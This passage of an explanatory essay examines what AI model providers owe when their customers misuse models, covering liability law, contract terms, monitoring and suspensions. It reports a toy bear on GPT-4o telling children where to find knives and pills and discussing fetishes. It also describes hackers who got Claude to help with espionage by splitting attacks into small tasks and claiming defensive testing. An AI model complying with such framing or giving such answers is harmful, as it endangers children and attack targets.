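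The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Supplying software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in return for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility. If the photo app's developer built a volunteer's free model into a paid app, the developer, not the volunteer, would be liable for the model's defects.

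The table applies both laws to an image model below the systemic-risk threshold.

| How the provider supplies the model | Must it document the model for businesses that build on it? | Does the Product Liability Directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Free under an open licence, by a volunteer | No | No |
| Free under an open licence, by a company promoting its other products | No, unless it makes money from the model | Unclear |
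| Flat licence of $15,000 a month | Yes | Yes |
| 3 cents an image | Yes | Yes |
| 15 percent of the app's revenue | Yes | Yes |

Even where the directive applies, it may do little for the people in the abusive images. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but an invasion of privacy is not enough on its own. A woman who needs treatment for depression after finding such an image could have a claim, while one who was humiliated but not ill would have to use other laws. A claimant would also have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The provider would say that a user had deliberately misused the model, but courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product, so that defence would be weaker if the provider had left out a filter that its competitors all used.

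### American proposals

American victims mostly depend on older laws about negligence and defective products. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to make AI companies pay without proof of fault. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, which is difficult because nobody has settled what reasonable care involves. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility. She would also make companies that host or deploy models pay a share when their own choices contribute to the harm.

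Some members of Congress want to settle the question with a new law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, two weeks after Garcia testified at a Senate hearing. It would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective design and failure to warn. Deployers could be liable too, for example if they substantially changed a system. Supporters say that toy and car makers already face such rules. Opponents of this approach worry that developers can't foresee every use of a general model, and that the threat of lawsuits would favour large companies that can afford lawyers.

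The RISE Act, proposed in June 2025 by Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, provided that the developers publish information about their models' design and limits. Lummis argues that professionals are trained to judge their tools. But a patient could be left without compensation if the doctor had no way to spot the model's error, because the doctor may not have been negligent and the developer would be immune.

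The White House took a broader position in March 2026, when it published a legislative framework asking Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models. Such a rule could protect a provider that knew what the photo app was doing, depending on how Congress defined the developer's own conduct.

AI companies disagree about how much protection from liability they should have. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Developers would qualify if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Both companies sell their models mainly by subscription and by the token, so payment terms don't explain their disagreement.

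California has moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, defendants there can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Another California law, AB 621, targets businesses that help services whose main purpose is making fake pornography of real people. The law presumes that a supplier is knowingly helping if it keeps such a service running for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. This presumption would apply to a model provider whether it charged a flat fee, a metered price or a share of revenue. The photo app would probably fall outside the law, because 92 percent of its images are innocent.

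Minnesota also passed a law against apps that digitally undress people, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. The judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), has no sympathy for such apps but thinks the law is too broad. The dispute is over which tools a state may ban, and a law that covers general image editors could lead providers to block lawful pictures too.

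### Moving the cost to the deployer

Whatever legislators decide, providers use contracts to pass much of the cost of harm to their customers. These contracts typically disclaim any guarantee of how the model will perform, cap what the provider can owe the customer, and include an *indemnity*, which is the customer's promise to cover the provider's losses if someone else sues the provider.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 provided its services "as is," apart from limited warranties. They capped OpenAI's liability to a customer at what that customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. The customer agreed to cover third-party claims over "Customer Applications," meaning whatever it had built on the model. In return, OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, again with exceptions.

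Under terms like these, the photo app could recover at most $180,000, a year of payments at $15,000 a month, however much a faulty model had cost its business. The cap would be the same under all three of its possible contracts. If a drug company paid only a royalty on future sales, it would owe nothing until a medicine reached pharmacies, so its payments in the previous 12 months, and therefore the cap, would be zero for years. A careful customer would insist on a minimum cap.

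None of this limits what a victim can claim. A woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to the app hasn't signed any contract, and two companies can't agree to give away her right to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract also can't exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person.

People who have accepted a provider's terms are in a weaker position. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI cited its terms of service to argue that the separate suit by women over Grok deepfakes belonged in Texas. The judge refused to move the case, but a company could try the same argument in another court. Someone with an account on a social network may have agreed to its terms years before a stranger used the network's AI to alter her photograph.

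An indemnity also protects the provider only as far as the customer can pay. Suppose a victim wins $1 million from the photo app's provider, and the app's developer has promised to cover such losses but has only $50,000. The provider must pay the victim the full amount but can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. H. L. Green had a similar promise from the company that ran its record counters but was still liable to the songs' owners. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring customers to buy insurance, though insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

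## What policing can reasonably be asked of a provider?

A contract can make the photo app pay for harm, but it doesn't let the provider see what the app is doing. What a provider can see and stop depends mainly on where the model runs and who keeps the records, so a reasonable duty to police has to be based on those two facts.

### What a provider can see and stop

With direct API access, the provider's machines receive every request and produce every answer. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These may contain prompts, responses and the results of *classifiers*, which are programs that sort content into categories such as violence or fraud. A provider in this position can investigate a complaint, refuse a single request or close an account.

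Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, don't want a supplier to keep their data. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of these logs, and makes them responsible for ensuring their users follow its rules. Under the Zero Data Retention option, OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. Automated checks still run, but they examine each exchange separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intent often becomes clear only across several exchanges, for example when people probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts.

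These contracts have exceptions. If a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, whatever retention option the customer has chosen. OpenAI can also give a particular customer written notice that it is withdrawing the no-retention option for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks.

When a cloud company resells a model, it may be the cloud company rather than the provider that sees the requests. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, recommends that any service running a model for customers monitor its use and enforce its own terms. The provider and the cloud company need to agree on who does this, since each could otherwise assume that the other is doing it.

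Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the provider may be unable to monitor how they use it. The provider can write a licence that prohibits harmful uses, but usually only the owner of the rights can enforce it, and the provider can't recall copies that others are already running. It therefore has to do most of its policing before release, by filtering the training data, testing whether users can strip out the safeguards, and perhaps offering the model through an API first. After release, it can watch public forums for signs of misuse, and websites that host models can remove versions altered to do harm.

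### What a sales report adds

A meter records how much a customer uses a model, but not for what purpose. The photo app's bill lists 500,000 images at 3 cents each and doesn't distinguish the 40,000 abusive ones from the rest. The provider may be able to learn more from its logs, but it doesn't need them to send the bill.

The sales reports that a revenue share requires can reveal more, and such contracts usually let the provider send an accountant to check the reports. If abusers pay triple for the photo app's loosely filtered tier, a report that separates the tiers would show a small part of the images bringing in about a fifth of the revenue. A careful provider would then have a reason to ask what those customers are buying, although the pattern doesn't prove abuse.

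Ordinary audit rights are less useful for safety than they sound. If the app reported $80,000 in sales instead of $100,000, the provider would lose $3,000, and its accountant would look for the missing receipts but have no reason to look at the pictures. To use an audit against abuse, the provider would need a right to test the app, read complaints and see how the developer dealt with them. It could ask for the same right in a flat-fee contract.

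A provider's knowledge of abuse can therefore be considered separately from its share of the revenue. Suppose one provider charges a flat fee and receives detailed reports that point to abuse, while another takes 15 percent and receives only a monthly total. The first has the stronger duty to investigate this app, even though it would lose no revenue if the abusive sales stopped. But the second can't escape the duty by choosing not to look if the app could easily produce a breakdown by tier, because what a provider could easily find out should count for something too.

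### From sign-up to suspension

Policing starts with finding out who the customer is. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested this in early 2026 by signing up for developer access to five companies' models. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear, taking under 15 minutes on each.

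Identity checks don't stop a determined customer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. Checks make it harder for a banned customer to return, but they reveal little about what an honest-looking customer intends to do.

A provider can learn more by requiring approval for sensitive uses, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some work in biology and cybersecurity. It could apply a similar rule to products for children. R.J. Cross, who worked on PIRG's tests, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has told it they are making a product for kids. A question on the sign-up form would produce that list. Some developers would lie, but the provider would then have a clear false statement to act on.

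The next measure is automated screening, whose flags are less reliable when abuse is rare. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of abusive images and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. In the photo app, it would catch 38,000 abusive images, miss 2,000, and flag 4,600 of the 460,000 innocent ones, so about 89 percent of its flags would be right. In an app of the same size where only one image in a thousand is abusive, it would flag 475 abusive images and 4,995 innocent ones, so fewer than 9 percent of its flags would be right. Refusing a flagged image only slightly annoys an innocent user, but closing an app's account because of such flags could destroy a lawful business, so a person should investigate before the provider closes an account.

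Investigators can compare flagged requests, read complaints and ask the deployer for an explanation. They may also find misuse that a filter missed. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The hackers had divided the attacks into small tasks that seemed innocent and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

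A provider's response should depend on how bad the abuse is and whose fault it is. If a developer left a filter off by mistake, the provider could send a warning, allow a week to fix it, and block the worst requests in the meantime. A warning would do little to stop a developer who sells an "undress" feature on purpose, so the provider should suspend that account at once and check whether the same person opens another.

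The last step is to tell people who need to know. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic notified organisations the hackers had attacked, as well as the authorities. Notifying victims is harder for the photo app's provider, which may have a woman's face but not her name. Running facial recognition on every abusive image to identify her would be a new invasion of privacy. A better approach is to give victims an easy way to complain, preserve the evidence when they do, and require the app to pass on complaints it receives.

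### The teddy bear

A 2025 case tested several of these steps. FoloToy, a Singapore toy maker, sold a $99 talking bear called Kumma that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. PIRG bought the bear and three other AI toys, and published its findings that November in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

With GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, and it discussed sexual fetishes at length. It explained how to light a match step by step only after the researchers switched it to a model from another company, Mistral. Some news reports attributed all of these answers to OpenAI. The owner could choose between models in a web portal, so one provider's safeguards covered only part of what the toy could do.

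Before PIRG published its report, OpenAI told the group that its policies require developers to "keep minors safe," that it offers tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) describes how OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking those policies after the report came out. Futurism reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit.

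The effect of the suspension is less clear. AFP reported that the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to FoloToy's website. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a full week of review, and that its portal then offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still cut off, while FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. That claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have got access through a new account or another company.

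PIRG tested Kumma again a year later, and the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two toys from other makers failed. One of them, a plastic rabbit sold for children as young as 3, had also given sexual answers the year before, and its maker had promised a review. Public pressure on FoloToy probably helped, but the models, the filters and the publicity all changed at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the suspension contributed.

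OpenAI could have found the problem earlier without better classifiers. Adults may lawfully discuss fetishes with a chatbot, so a filter based only on the text might not have flagged the conversation. It was harmful because the chatbot was in a stuffed bear and the user was supposed to be a child. A provider that knew its model was being used in a toy could have set stricter filters for that customer, or bought the bear and talked to it for an hour, as PIRG did. None of the published accounts mentions OpenAI taking a share of the toy's sales, and it would not have needed one to do either.

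Other companies can also make up for what a provider misses. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that Amazon now requires brands selling AI toys to get its approval first and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Amazon can keep a toy out of its store even when the toy's maker has changed models to get around a provider's ban.

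### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, match a company's duty to its part in a harm. They apply to businesses of every size. They aren't legally binding, but many companies have adopted them.

The principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it. A restaurant that refuses to serve people because of their race causes a harm. A clothing company contributes to a harm if it changes an order at the last minute and refuses to move the deadline, so that its supplier forces staff to work illegal hours. The company is only directly linked to a harm if the supplier secretly sends the sewing to a workshop that employs children, against the company's instructions.

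A company that causes a harm should stop causing it and help repair it. One that contributes to a harm should stop contributing, help repair it, and use its *leverage* to reduce whatever harm remains. Leverage is the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A company that is only linked to a harm doesn't have to repair it, but should still use its leverage. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, for example by acting with other customers or suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whom this would hurt.

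The photo app's provider could fall into either of the last two categories. If it uses good filters and a few users find a way around them, it is probably only linked to the abuse. If it knows about the 40,000 images a month and leaves the filters loose, it contributes to it. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the principles, argued in a 2017 comment on banks that the two categories form a continuum. Where a company falls on it depends on how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how good its efforts to prevent the harm were.

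The size of the company's profit is not one of these tests. Providers that earn $1,200 and $3,100 from the abuse are in the same category if they did and knew the same things. The official commentary mentions benefit once, in a warning that the public may see a company as complicit if it is "seen to benefit from an abuse committed by that party," but it doesn't make benefit a separate test.

A revenue share can still increase a provider's leverage. The provider could offer to cut its rate from 15 to 14 percent if the photo app's developer spent the $1,000 a month it saved on better safety filters. It could also write safety conditions into a negotiated contract, which small customers who buy from a price list seldom get. But if the app supplied half of a small provider's income, the developer would have leverage too, because it could threaten to take its business elsewhere.

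### Objections to policing by providers

Privacy is a serious objection, because people send AI applications their medical questions, legal problems and family photographs. A provider that reads everything to find abuse exposes far more innocent people than guilty ones. The objection justifies limits on who may see content and for how long, but not a complete ban on checking. OpenAI previewed one attempt at such limits, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a risk. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys.

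This system has drawbacks too. If OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged exchange, they can't easily tell a mistake from real abuse unless the customer shares it. An honest hospital would probably do so to clear its name, but a dishonest customer would refuse, and OpenAI would have to decide from only a category and a severity score.

A wrong decision can end a business that depends on one model. Payment companies' treatment of lawful merchants shows that this can easily happen when a supplier earns little from a customer and fears a penalty. In a fair process, the provider would tell the developer what it found, allow an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and use the narrowest measure that works. For the photo app, that probably means turning off edits that undress people and leaving the other features running. Delay is harder to defend when the images show children,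 so the provider should then suspend first and hear any appeal quickly.

Small deployers may also struggle with the paperwork. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) studied businesses that modify other companies' models. They warn that regulation can burden small businesses more than large ones, and that making the original developers responsible could encourage them to be too restrictive. The original developers also can't predict every risk that a modification creates. Williams et al. still expect that some regulation of the original developers will be necessary, partly because rules for thousands of very different downstream businesses would be hard to apply.

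A provider doesn't have to impose the same checks on every customer. The developer of a recipe app could answer two questions at sign-up and hear nothing more unless something went wrong, while a company that makes toys or edits photographs of strangers could face tests before launch. The provider can also pay more of the cost. A $5,000 audit would take half of the photo app's $10,000 monthly profit, but a filter that the provider builds once can protect every app that uses its model.

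Inspection also creates a competition problem, because a provider that sells its own applications, as OpenAI does, may learn what to copy from a deployer. If the photo app's sales reports showed that 40 percent of its revenue came from restoring old family pictures, a provider planning its own photo editor would find that very useful. OpenAI promises not to train its models on API customers' data unless they agree, but a product team could use sales figures without training a model on them. A provider could also use a safety complaint as an excuse to suspend a rival.

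One solution is for the provider to keep its abuse investigators apart from the people who design and sell products, and to prohibit the use of safety data for any other purpose. An independent auditor could examine the sales reports and tell the provider only what it is owed and whether anything suggests abuse. Deployers would have more reason to trust these promises if the provider paid a penalty for breaking them. A revenue share worsens the problem because the provider needs more of the deployer's commercial data, though it also gives the provider some reason to want the deployer to succeed.

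### Five cases compared

The flat licence in the table is one that lets the customer run the model on its own machines. If the provider ran the model instead, it would know and control about as much as it does under the metered API.

| Case | Knowledge | Control | Benefit | What the provider can reasonably be asked to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence | What the customer disclosed, and later complaints | Contract terms, updates and renewal | Fixed until renewal | Ask about the intended use, test the model before delivery, act on reports |
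| Metered API | Volume, and usually the content | Can refuse a request or close an account at once | Rises with use | Take every step from sign-up checks to notifying victims |
| Marketplace commission | Often only totals, because the cloud company handles the requests | Shared with the cloud company | Rises with use, less the commission | Agree on who monitors, share reports of abuse, support suspensions |
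| Negotiated share of a drug's sales | Research use at first, then sales reports | Strong during research, weak once the drug is on sale | Possibly very large, and years late | Screen the research for dangerous work, question signs of unlawful selling |
| Equity stake | Investor reports, and more with a board seat | Votes and influence, depending on the size of the stake | Rises with the company's value | Raise known abuse with the board, vote for safeguards |

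When a provider learns of possible misuse by a particular customer, its general duty to run a decent system becomes a duty to do something about that customer. A metered provider with a million accounts can't study each one, but after three credible complaints about the photo app, it has to investigate. A provider whose licensed model runs elsewhere can't control how the model is used, but it can still warn the authorities or refuse to renew the license.

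How much a provider can do, and how soon, depends on how much control it has. The metered API provider can block the next abusive image, so it has little excuse for waiting until the end of the month. In the marketplace case, the cloud company may be the one that can block it. If so, the cloud company has the duty to act quickly, even if it keeps only a fifth of the money, but the provider still has to pass on what it knows.

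The provider's benefit adds fewer duties. It can help decide who pays for a filter, and it gives outsiders a reason to check the provider's decisions when suspending a customer would be expensive for it. But a large benefit can't make up for a lack of control. Suppose a provider receives 1 percent of a drug's $4 billion in sales and then learns that the drug company is hiding side effects. It can demand an explanation, use any audit rights it has and alert the regulator, but switching off its model won't take the drug off the market.

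A shareholder's control depends more on the size of its stake than on the profit the stake brings. A provider that owns 40 percent of the photo app's company may be able to replace the managers who sell the abusive tier. One with 2 percent and no board seat can object and then sell its shares, but the sale wouldn't stop the app from making abusive images unless the provider also supplied the model and withdrew it.
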